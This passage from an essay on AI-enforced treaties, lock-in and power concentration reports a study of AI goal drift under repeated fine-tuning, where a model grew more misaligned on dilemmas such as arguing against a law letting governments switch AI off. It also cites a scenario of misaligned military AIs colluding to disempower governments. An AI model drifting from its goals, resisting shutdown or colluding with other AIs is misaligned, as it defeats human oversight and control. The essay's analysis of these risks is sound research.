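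Competition between societies seems harder to remove. A government with complete control at home could still be vulnerable to attack from abroad, and the attacker would have advanced technology too. Karnofsky suggests three ways this danger might end. The first country to automate scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' progress from a lead of a few months, and then dominate everyone else. Major powers might divide the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack.

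*AGI and Lock-in* explains how a dominant institution could resist disruption, but two rival states that sign a treaty may each remain strong enough to disrupt it. Until they had given enough force to a treaty AI, or bound their own armies to the treaty, the treaty would face the kind of competition that Karnofsky thinks might never end.

Continued competition might not keep the future open. If societies had to compete for survival, the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings might spread through the galaxy, regardless of what anyone wanted. Karnofsky considers this future predictable, and it closely resembles Assadi's evolutionary future. Hanson also accepts that competition could eventually make one set of values dominant. Karnofsky describes a third possibility, in which people deliberately prevent both outcomes and preserve a diverse and unpredictable world.

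There is a general argument that lock-in will happen eventually. A society that avoids it one year can still choose it the next, while even a few years under leaders who want it might be enough to make it last indefinitely. If the chance of lock-in were 1% per century, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be 63%. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar argument and add that if lock-in ever became permanently unlikely, that would mean society had stabilised to some extent.

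But the argument works only if locked-in societies almost never break down, which Hanson disputes. If they also had a 1% chance of ending in each century, the world would keep moving in and out of lock-in and spend about half its time locked in. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in, and thinks most of his case for the century's importance would hold without it.

### Evidence that could separate the two sides

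Researchers can already study parts of this dispute. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines the hypothesis that an AI with the right goals will generally lose them after enough modifications, even if developers keep testing it with the same imperfect methods. Developers correct the drift they can see, but hidden drift survives and may build up. If so, a durable institution could not rely on a fixed set of loyalty tests.

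In one simulation, 10,000 agents all began with the right goals but differed in how readily they drifted. Testing removed the agents that drifted quickly, so the decline was surprisingly slow. It followed the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 to 1,000 rounds did about as much damage as going from 10 to 100. With a different starting mix of agents, hidden drift had more time to accumulate. The result therefore depends on how easily developers can find AI systems that seldom drift, which nobody knows yet.

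Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment with real language models. They fine-tuned the models, then gave them dilemmas, such as whether to write misleading arguments against a law that would let governments switch AI off. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters drifted very little. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, and the researchers could not explain why. They judged the hypothesis probably false for the AI agents of the time. Both models are now old, and the experiment is weak evidence about systems meant to run for centuries.

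Their hypothesis is about changes that build up over successive modifications, which regular resets are meant to prevent. A useful experiment would run many long-lived agents on the same work, reset half of them regularly, and compare how far each group moved from its original goal. If the agents that were never reset also stayed close to their original goal, Hanson's doubts about stable values would look weaker. If even the reset agents changed in the same direction while learning the facts needed for each task, resets would not be enough.

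Researchers could also measure whether copies fail independently. If each of three copies errs 1% of the time, independent errors should produce about 3 wrong majorities in 10,000 decisions. Finding 50 would mean that the copies shared flaws, and that adding more copies would help much less than this calculation implies. Progress in reading AI systems' thoughts could help show whether their goals are separate from the rest of what they know. Researchers could test Hanson's comparison with software if AI took over maintaining large programs for decades. If he is right, the programs should become steadily harder to change.

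No practical experiment could confirm the longest predictions directly. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk of failure was below 7 in 10 million, researchers would have to watch a thousand institutions for about 4,300 years without seeing any fail. Simulations could run much faster, but they would cover only the dangers their designers thought to include.

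## The objection that stable agreements entrench whoever holds power

An AI that can enforce treaties for a thousand years will also enforce bad ones for that long. A treaty's terms largely reflect the balance of power when the parties sign. At present the losers can wait for that balance to change. After losing a war in 1842, China ceded Hong Kong Island to Britain and opened five ports on British terms. Britain gave up its legal privileges in China in 1943 and returned Hong Kong in 1997, when it could no longer realistically hold the territory. If a machine with overwhelming force had guaranteed the original terms, they might still apply.

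The objection is hard to answer because an enforcer that makes promises credible also takes away a weak party's chance to renegotiate. Rivals can't trust each other's promises because either one could grow stronger and reopen the deal, but doing so is often the only way for a weak party to get better terms.

Stable agreements could harm weaker parties to the negotiations, parties left out of them, citizens whose leaders sign for their own benefit, and people not yet born.

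### Weaker parties at the table

In the earlier example, the prize is worth 10 and a war would cost each side 1. A would win today with a probability of 90%, so war is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. But B is growing, and in ten years the odds will be even. A settlement reached then would give each side between 4 and 6. A would do better to attack now than to wait for that settlement, so B has reason to accept a permanent share of 2 or less today. B would sign because it prefers the pact to an immediate attack, so its consent is little evidence that the terms are fair.

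Whether B has lost depends on what A would have done without the agreement. If A would have attacked, even a share of 1 is a gain for B. But great powers sometimes let a rival grow, as Britain did with the United States in the nineteenth century. If A was bluffing, B has permanently given up at least 2 units to avoid a war that A would not have started.

A weak party may also sign because it doesn't understand what it is selling, or needs money too badly to wait. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government handed every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country could make the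 same mistake by trading its claim to resources in space for debt relief. It would be harder to recover from after AGI, because people could no longer earn back much wealth by working.

### Parties that nobody invited

Forethought's basic case for early deals is that all the parties improve their prospects by their own standards "and nobody else is hurt", but a deal can easily hurt people who aren't party to it.

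Suppose A and B each hold 45% of the world's power and resources, and C holds 10%. While A and B are rivals, C is fairly safe. If A attacked C, B could take advantage, and C could join B to make 55% against 45%. Now suppose A and B sign a binding pact never to fight each other and to divide everything between them. Together they outweigh C by nine to one. If seizing C's share costs each of them 1 unit, each ends up with 49 of the original 100 units instead of 45, C falls from 10 to zero, and 2 units are lost. Anyone who checked only whether both signatories were better off would still judge the pact a success.

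C could try to break up the pact by offering A help against B. Ordinary alliances often break up this way, and their victims sometimes recover. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland among themselves in 1795. Poland became independent again in 1918, after the three empires had fought each other in the First World War and collapsed. If the empires had been unable to break their agreement, the Poles might have waited much longer for independence.

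### Whether law would protect people among AIs

Humanity could also be left out of an agreement. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes a world in which every country's military depends wholly on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the American and Chinese systems both had goals that their makers did not intend, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the two systems' goals differed.

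Robin Hanson is less worried about AI with unfamiliar goals. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he points out that someone choosing a new country looks for work, cheap goods and safety from theft, and pays little attention to surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. While robots are roughly as capable as people, he argues, the best ones to have around are skilled, law-abiding trading partners. Once robots are far more capable, people will have little to sell them and will be like pensioners who retire abroad, who can live comfortably on their savings as long as the locals respect property rights. His later post *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others who look, talk and act very differently.

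This argument depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as with people, so that a robot that robbed a pensioner would weaken a rule that protects its own property. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems able to merge would not need such rules, so trying to preserve human law into the AI era would probably be futile. Dai also objects that a comfortable retirement for humanity could still waste most of what the universe's resources might have achieved.

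Dai's pessimism may be justified even if AI systems never merge. Separate systems would need rules to keep peace among themselves, but those rules would not have to cover people. European states had fought one another for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. European law usually failed to protect African rulers who hoped it would. In 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, signed a mining concession after verbal assurances that only a few miners would come. He sent envoys to London to protest when he learned what the document allowed, but a British company conquered his kingdom in 1893.

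Some countries did better. Siam kept its independence, partly because Britain and France each preferred a neutral neighbour to a border with the other. In 1896 they agreed to keep their troops out of its central region. But two powers that trusted an AI to keep the peace between them would no longer need a buffer.

The colonial comparison is limited because developers can try to build AI systems that care about people's rights, whereas nobody designed the European empires. If developers succeed, people could be safe among very powerful AI systems. But they would then be relying on the systems' values, and Hanson hoped to make that unnecessary.

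### Leaders who sign for themselves

A treaty between two countries is in practice a deal between the few people who govern them. Some of those most hopeful about AI-enforced settlements concede that if AI systems are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could expropriate everyone else and make the result permanent.

Rulers have protected each other from their own subjects before. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent an army to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary. A treaty AI whose goal was to preserve both signatories' governments would intervene in the same way automatically, even if the government giving the help no longer wanted to.

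Until now, even dictators have needed many people to cooperate. A president who wants to dissolve parliament by force needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to obey it. Afterwards, the president needs officials to run the country and workers to produce goods and services to tax. If enough of these people refuse, the attempt fails. AI that obeyed only the president could do all their jobs.

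*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself. Making AI reliably obedient reduces the danger of an AI takeover but could increase the danger from the people who control it. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. In this estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. The post rates company leaders as less of a threat, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop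 it. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model, so the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the 23%.

Autocrats are already interested in replacing their subordinates with AI. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that dictators usually have to choose between loyalty and competence, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. AI could ease this problem by monitoring subordinates or doing their work. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

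Gunitsky doubts that this will free rulers from depending on people. The engineers who maintain the systems do work that a ruler can't evaluate, so they could delay a warning by a few hours during a coup or decide which threats the ruler sees. Many autocracies will also have to rent their AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models until the government lifted the restrictions. Jie (Jason) Lian (2026), writing in the Journal of Democracy, adds that surveillance alone doesn't enforce anything, and that enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey.

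These are good reasons to expect trouble for autocrats who automate now, but much weaker reasons for optimism about AGI. AGI could by definition do the engineers' work too, and it could direct robots to make the arrests. A ruler would still have to stay in power until then, and in the meantime a small group of engineers might be able to make the AI systems loyal to themselves.

Leaders might also neglect their citizens without seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what workers think. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments to states that live on oil income, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and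 Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for generous public services. The Gulf states suggest a narrower worry, that citizens may live well but have little power to make their rulers keep providing for them. If those rulers signed a permanent treaty that ignored their citizens' interests, the citizens would depend on their continued generosity.

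### People not yet born

Every treaty binds some people who had no say in it, but later generations can normally withdraw or renegotiate. They may need to, because bargains often contain moral mistakes. When delegates wrote the American constitution in 1787, they conceded to states in the Deep South that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and they barred any amendment that would lift the restriction sooner. Enslaved people had no seat at the convention. Congress banned the imports from the first day it could. If the delegates had made the clause permanent and given an AI the power to enforce it, later opponents of the imports could have won every election and still failed to end them.

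Future people might not object to bad terms, because rulers could design them to be loyal. MacAskill makes this point in an essay for Forethought, where he contrasts such a population with the usual picture of a dictatorship full of people who secretly hate it. The designed subjects' enthusiasm would be sincere, but it would not be evidence that the regime was good, since the rulers would have put it there.

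Values could also become entrenched without a dictator. Science may advance partly because older scientists die and younger ones take up better ideas, and moral progress may work similarly. If parents and companies design new minds to share the norms of the day, they could unintentionally end that process. Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent, like the political extremist MacAskill imagines, who proves their loyalty by making it irrevocable.

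A pact could have these effects even if it was temporary at first, since its stability could grow in stages. If leaders secured 10 years of stability, then 20, then 40, and kept doubling, seven rounds would add up to 1,270 years. If each round had a 95% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeeded would be about 70%.

### Whom the replies help

Defenders of durable agreements can reply that the alternative may be war. This is a strong answer to a weaker party in the negotiations, which keeps something it would otherwise lose. It also matters to the other three groups, because a war fought with advanced weapons could kill bystanders and citizens and prevent future people from existing. But it supports only the terms that prevent war. In the example with three parties, suppose that without a pact there is a 20% chance that A and B would fight, and that their war would destroy C. C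 could then expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 without a pact. It should welcome any pact that leaves it with more than 8, but it has no reason to accept one that leaves it with nothing. A and B could promise not to fight each other without dividing up C or guaranteeing each other's rulers.

*Singleton*, a blog post on the risks and benefits of world government, expects such a government to reduce the danger of nuclear war, respond better to pandemics and make it possible to regulate risky technologies. But it also argues that a stable global tyranny, maintained with the help of mass surveillance, would itself be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's entire future.

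Another reply compares a deal between two powers with outright victory by one. Forethought points out that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go, while even two separate systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and trade between people with different moral views. Future generations would benefit from this, though two systems are not many. The comparison also weakens C's complaint if A or B would otherwise have conquered everything, because C would then have lost its share anyway. C is worse off only if the rivalry would have continued, which nobody can know when the pact is signed.

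The comparison is a weaker answer to the objection when leaders sign in their own interest rather than their citizens'. Citizens benefit from a second system only if they can move to it, and two rulers who wanted to stay in power could agree to return each other's refugees. If A and B sign before either knows which will be stronger, they might agree on fairer terms, but this wouldn't help C, which already knows it is weak.

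A third reply is that people need some permanence to protect their rights. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes a passage in which MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", meaning that society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In principle, permanent protections could help all four groups. A pact could guarantee C's territory, give citizens rights against their leaders, limit what a strong signatory may demand from a weak one, and ban the design of obedient minds, while leaving other questions open to revision.

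Hanson responds that a body strong enough to limit competition between values, or to make the world stop and deliberate, could itself lock in one set of values. He also suspects that many people favour central control because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose the competition. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he used to be somewhat comforted that existing governments seem incapable of running a whole world. But futarchy, a system he proposed in which people choose goals and betting markets choose policies, might be able to. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents happy, it might block every rival while humanity slowly dwindled towards extinction. A treaty AI could be at least as competent, so a badly chosen goal would be just as dangerous.

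Someone also has to write guarantees into the agreement. A and B might protect C if they care about it, or if C can still cause them trouble. Citizens are in a worse position when the negotiators are leaders who would gain from leaving citizens' rights out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. That would make it harder for a few leaders to settle everything among themselves, but it would have to happen before they had AI that could replace everyone whose cooperation they need.

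## The case for agreements that can be revised

A treaty that nobody can change would keep the peace but also preserve its drafters' mistakes. Some writers therefore want agreements strong enough to prevent war that people can still correct. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), argue that markets and democratic government, suitably adapted, are the best way to run even a far future with AGI and space settlements.

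Advocates of revisable agreements compare today's predictions of permanent catastrophe with those of Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism and concluded that it would collapse. Instead, democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil, in ways that nobody could have planned. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because workers in Marx's time had influence through their ability to strike and the army's need for soldiers, and AGI could remove both.

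### Why keep decisions open

Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument is that elections can correct errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy is best, and the losers accept the result because they may win next time. Correcting errors should become more valuable after AGI. The future could go in many more directions, so governments will make more mistakes, and a bad policy could last much longer, for example under a dictator who doesn't age.

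They also question how lock-in would come about. The argument that AI-run institutions could last for ages assumes an institution that is already dominant, and none has ever existed. Whether one could arise is mainly a political question, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help to prevent it. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) similarly criticises MacAskill's book for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and ignoring the institutions that keep values diverse.

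This argument is persuasive about power within a democracy but less so about power between countries, because a country's elections and courts mostly protect its own citizens. A democracy with a large enough lead in AI could still dominate every other country.

Goldstein and Salib point out that liberal societies already have many ways to make commitments, such as contracts, elections and legislation, which differ in how strongly they bind people and for how long. A deal backed by AI could bind people much more strongly and for much longer, but Goldstein and Salib find it unclear why bargainers would want that.

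Parties to an agreement probably wouldn't want most of its terms to be permanent. But a declining great power has a clear reason to want lasting terms, since a short agreement may expire just as its rival becomes strong enough to take more. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that many groups might want to rule out certain events forever, such as the use of a weapon that could destroy civilisation.

### How extending the vote makes a promise credible

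A promise can be credible without fixed terms. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite sets taxes and the poor can revolt. A revolution might fail and would destroy much of the country's wealth. Its chance of success varies over time, so the elite has reason to share its wealth only when that chance is high.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the poor get 20. In one year out of ten, a crisis gives the poor a 60% chance of winning a revolution, which would permanently reduce output to 70. If the winners take everything, revolting is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42 a year to the poor. Even if the rich gave them the whole 100 in every crisis year, the poor would be too weak to demand more than 20 in the other years, so they would average 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. This is less than 42, so they revolt.

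Now suppose the rich extend the vote, and the poor majority sets taxes that give it 50 every year. Both groups are better off than they would be after a revolution. The rich keep 50, whereas a revolution would leave them with an average of 0.4 × 70 = 28.

This is the same problem that A and B had when power was shifting between them, and the vote solves it without fixing the terms. Voters can change the tax rate whenever they like, and they keep that power because removing it would take either broad consent or a coup.

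AGI could undermine this solution. If robot armies made revolution impossible, the rich would have no reason to extend the vote, and a coup would be easier. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary people powerful weapons, and that AI agents with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. But citizens who could threaten their government with these weapons could also threaten one another, and AI soldiers that bargain for themselves might demand more than redistribution. In the Forethought interview *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib also discuss how loyal AI bureaucrats and militaries could make autocracy more competitive.

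Great powers would also need a substitute for the vote. They could set up a joint council to revise their treaty, but the stronger state could ignore the council's decisions unless an enforcer or a balance of forces stopped it.

### What has to stay fixed

MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that a society may have to lock in a few things to keep the rest open to change. In a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that without any restrictions, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would eventually suppress all the others. He therefore wants to protect free speech, and suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market.

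*AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that only a few endorsed processes could change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An AI guarding such an institution would judge decisions by how people reached them, not by whether the founders would have liked them. For example, it would stop a coup but carry out a properly passed law that reversed the founders' favourite policy. Building such an institution would take some of the same techniques as building a permanent regime, so a mistake in its design could also be permanent.

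The founders would have to define a valid vote, which becomes difficult when anyone can create voters. If 200 million people vote and a company can run 250 million AI systems that share its opinions, the company wins every election. Goldstein and Salib would consider denying the vote to AI systems that simply serve a particular person. For AI systems with their own preferences, the law could cap their total share of the vote, limit how fast they reproduce, or require random variation in the views of new ones. Many of these rules would have to be ones that an ordinary majority couldn't change. Goldstein and Salib therefore also need to fix some rules so that other decisions can be revised, which makes their disagreement with MacAskill narrower than it first appears.

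Countries in a joint government would have the same problem if one could rapidly increase its population. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours giving each country a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries don't get too much power. It acknowledges that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate as populations change.

The most ambitious proposal for keeping questions open is the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. MacAskill thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this if it meant getting the answer right before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems.

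Goldstein and Salib worry that a proposal for society to reflect for a long time before changing radically would be illiberal in practice. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect for that long before changing radically would have to block even modest growth. If ordinary public debate counts as reflection, liberal societies have been reflecting for centuries, so it is unclear what the proposal adds. An AI could do the thinking in an hour, but someone would then have to either force people to obey its conclusions or let the AI try to persuade them.

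The objection about growth is weaker if an agreement postpones only a few irreversible acts. People could get much richer within the solar system while they decided what to do with other stars. But somebody would still have to stop every group that wanted to leave early, and Hanson's worry about powerful central bodies applies to whoever did that.

### Fixed terms and review dates

The simplest way to make an agreement revisable is to give it an end date. Forethought suggests that great powers could first divide only the resources they expect to use within about 20 years, and commit to negotiating over the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if their values change or if they have relied on bad advice from AI systems they don't fully understand.

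A precedent for revisable agreements is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought thinks the review provision may have made the treaty possible. The treaty had no expiry date, though. After 30 years, any of the main parties could call a conference to reconsider it, but none has, so it has stayed in force. In 1991 the parties also agreed to ban mining in Antarctica. But Antarctica was an easy case, since nobody expected it to decide who would dominate the world.

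A real expiry date can start an arms race. Suppose a territory yields 10 a year, and two equally strong states agree to split it evenly for 20 years. The next split will match each side's chance of winning a war at that time. Near the end of the term, either state can spend 10 on weapons. If only one does, its chance of winning rises to 70% and it gets 7 a year instead of 5, a gain of 40 over the next 20 years. Both therefore buy the weapons, the odds stay even, and each is 10 worse off. Forethought warns that such a race could make the original deal collapse before it expires.

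Shorter terms would reduce the prize. With a four-year term, the weapons would bring in only 8, so neither state would buy them unless the advantage carried over into later terms. A lead in AI might well carry over, because a country could use it to get further ahead.

### Promises to renegotiate

Even without a race, the party that is stronger when a deal expires can dictate new terms, so the weaker party could lose the deal's protection just when it needs it. Forethought accepts that this would lose much of the benefit of a longer deal.

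A strong party sometimes gives up power on schedule. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Under the interim agreement, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40%, and began moving management of the system away from an American company.

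The United States accepted this because it wanted to move quickly and to control early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. Everyone also expected its technological lead to shrink. It still needed the other members, since a global system required ground stations in their countries. Forethought notes that the United States might refuse a similar bargain over AGI if it expected to become more dominant.

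The United Nations made a similar promise with a worse result. Many founding members disliked giving five great powers a veto in the Security Council, and according to the Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion*, they saw it as a temporary measure to be tested for ten years. The Charter provided for a later review conference, which a German diplomat quoted in the Global Governance Forum's *The 2024 UN “Summit of the Future”* considers a major factor in winning over small and medium-sized states. But any amendment needs the consent of all five veto holders, and the conference has never met. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) counts seven draft resolutions vetoed in 2024, the most since 1986, and calls an amendment to reform the veto unlikely in the near future.

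A promise to renegotiate therefore seems to protect the weaker party only to the extent that it can still withhold something the stronger party wants when the time comes. This is a problem for *AGI and World Government*, which recommends that a multinational AGI project start under interim rules, with a binding duty to replace them after a certain number of years. Waiting is sensible, because people will design a better world government once they have thought more about it and have AGI to help them. But the paper recommends this for a project that might become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. If one member had gained control of the project by the time the rules were due to be replaced, nobody could make that member renegotiate.

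### Ending an agreement when it is safe

A fixed expiry date has little to do with whether an agreement is still needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes restrictions that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how states could recognise when that condition has been met. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and none of them can shut down another's data centres. They comply mainly to protect their reputations.

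A good condition for raising the limit should track the danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some control, and preferably have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on the danger, and companies could stockpile chips to use as soon as it passed. A panel of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might weigh the risks differently. States could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose.

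Finke recommends starting with a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before agreeing on binding cuts. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose the limit immediately and leave only the conditions for later.

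If the limit lapses when talks fail, the government least worried about AI can reject every proposal and wait for the limit to end. The most worried government can likewise block any change if the limit continues until everyone agrees. Finke mentions the option of letting a smaller group of signatories decide, which would weaken both vetoes.

### Exit clauses

Finke would also let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement might catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is around four months, so this notice period should let the signatories stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave the clause out.

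States have used withdrawal clauses in arms control. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many countries don't recognise that withdrawal as valid. Even without such a clause, international law allows a state to withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions.

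An exit clause can make a promise worthless when power is shifting. In the earlier example, B could get 4 by fighting immediately, and A offered it a lasting share of 4.5. If A can leave next year, when its chance of winning will be 90%, B can expect at most 2 after that, so B fights now. The clause would be harmless if A had to give notice while the odds were still even, because B could still fight at that point and get 4. The notice period therefore has to be longer than the shift in power takes. Four months might be enough if a rival starts building only after it gives notice, but not if it has prepared in secret.

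### Caps and later review

Another option is to limit how much anyone can sign away. Forethought suggests that a society might stop individuals from pledging more than, say, 10% of their claim on future resources, so that even a foolish deal would leave them with most of it. The proposal is for private deals, and the same cap could be too low for a treaty.

Suppose an enforcer can protect only part of the prize for B, and the two sides will bargain over the rest next year. If the protected part is 1, 9 is left, and A could get 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 by fighting for it. That leaves B at most 1.9 of the rest, or 2.9 in total, less than the 4 it can get by fighting now. B's best possible total reaches 4 only when the protected part is about 2.2. If the protected part is slightly more than 4, B is better off with peace however badly it does in the later bargaining. A and B therefore need lasting terms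 for between about a fifth and two fifths of the prize, and can safely bargain over the rest later.

Forethought also considers letting an impartial judge void a deal if one party seriously misjudged it, given what people could have known at the time. Courts already release people from some contracts signed by mistake or under duress, and these deals could allow release on broader grounds. The parties could also agree in advance that a future AI model will void the deal if it finds they planned it badly. The judge would have to distinguish mistakes from the regret of a party that made a reasonable bet and lost.

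Letting a judge void an agreement weakens a promise less than an exit clause does, because the party that wants to escape doesn't make the decision. In the example, B would get 4.5 if the deal stood and at most 2 if the judge voided it. B should still accept if it expects to get 2 from a voided deal and puts the chance of voiding below 20%. But duress would be a dangerous reason to void a peace treaty. B signs to avoid a war, and a judge who voided every deal made under threat of war would void many of the treaties that prevent wars.

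### Who has to agree to a change

A and B lose no credibility by allowing changes that both accept. Neither can use such changes to take advantage of the other, and treaties normally allow them. A treaty AI would have to allow them too, so its makers should not design it to defend the original text against a joint decision to amend that text. They would also have to decide who may make that joint decision, because two leaders could use it to remove protections for their own citizens.

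Revision by mutual consent does little for outsiders whom the treaty harms. If A and B have divided up C's territory, neither has much reason to give it back. An independent review could order them to, but A and B would then be less certain of what they had signed. How much less certain depends on what the review may change. If it could take 0.3 from each of them and give it to C, B would still have 4.2, more than it could get by fighting. If it could take more than 0.5 from B, or change how A and B divide the remainder, B might reject the treaty and fight while the odds were even.

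## Can each side verify what the other's AI will do?

A state can rely on a treaty AI, a merged successor or a rival's treaty-obeying army only if it can verify what the other side has built. It would need to find out how much computing power the other side uses, which AI system it is running, and how that system will behave. Inspectors might count every chip in a data centre and confirm that the chips run an approved system, yet still not know whether the system would refuse an order to attack.

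Verification starts with turning a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. "Our AI is safe" is too vague, but "nobody used this data centre for a training run above the limit last month" might work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point. The paper, written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight could include an inspector's visit, proof a cryptographic record, and infrastructure a monitoring device wired into a data centre. What each method detects and reveals depends on the claim. Some methods are much more mature than others, and Shih and colleagues think finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

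### Counting the chips

Computing power is the easiest of the three to check, because AI chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that states could track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors track the ingredients for weapons.

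Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that depends on finding them. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips.

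An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a thousand would take 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Satellites might therefore miss a cluster of a thousand H100s that was breaking the treaty.

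Other evidence could help, such as electricity use, sales records and whistleblower reports. The research group Epoch AI has used public documents and satellite images to locate the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large facilities, and intelligence agencies could presumably do much better. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. But between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, and a secret project would need only a thousand. If states could track all new chips, they would have to find these chips only once, when the agreement began.

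Inspectors will also need to find smaller and smaller clusters. The draft treaty cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve the run. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail.

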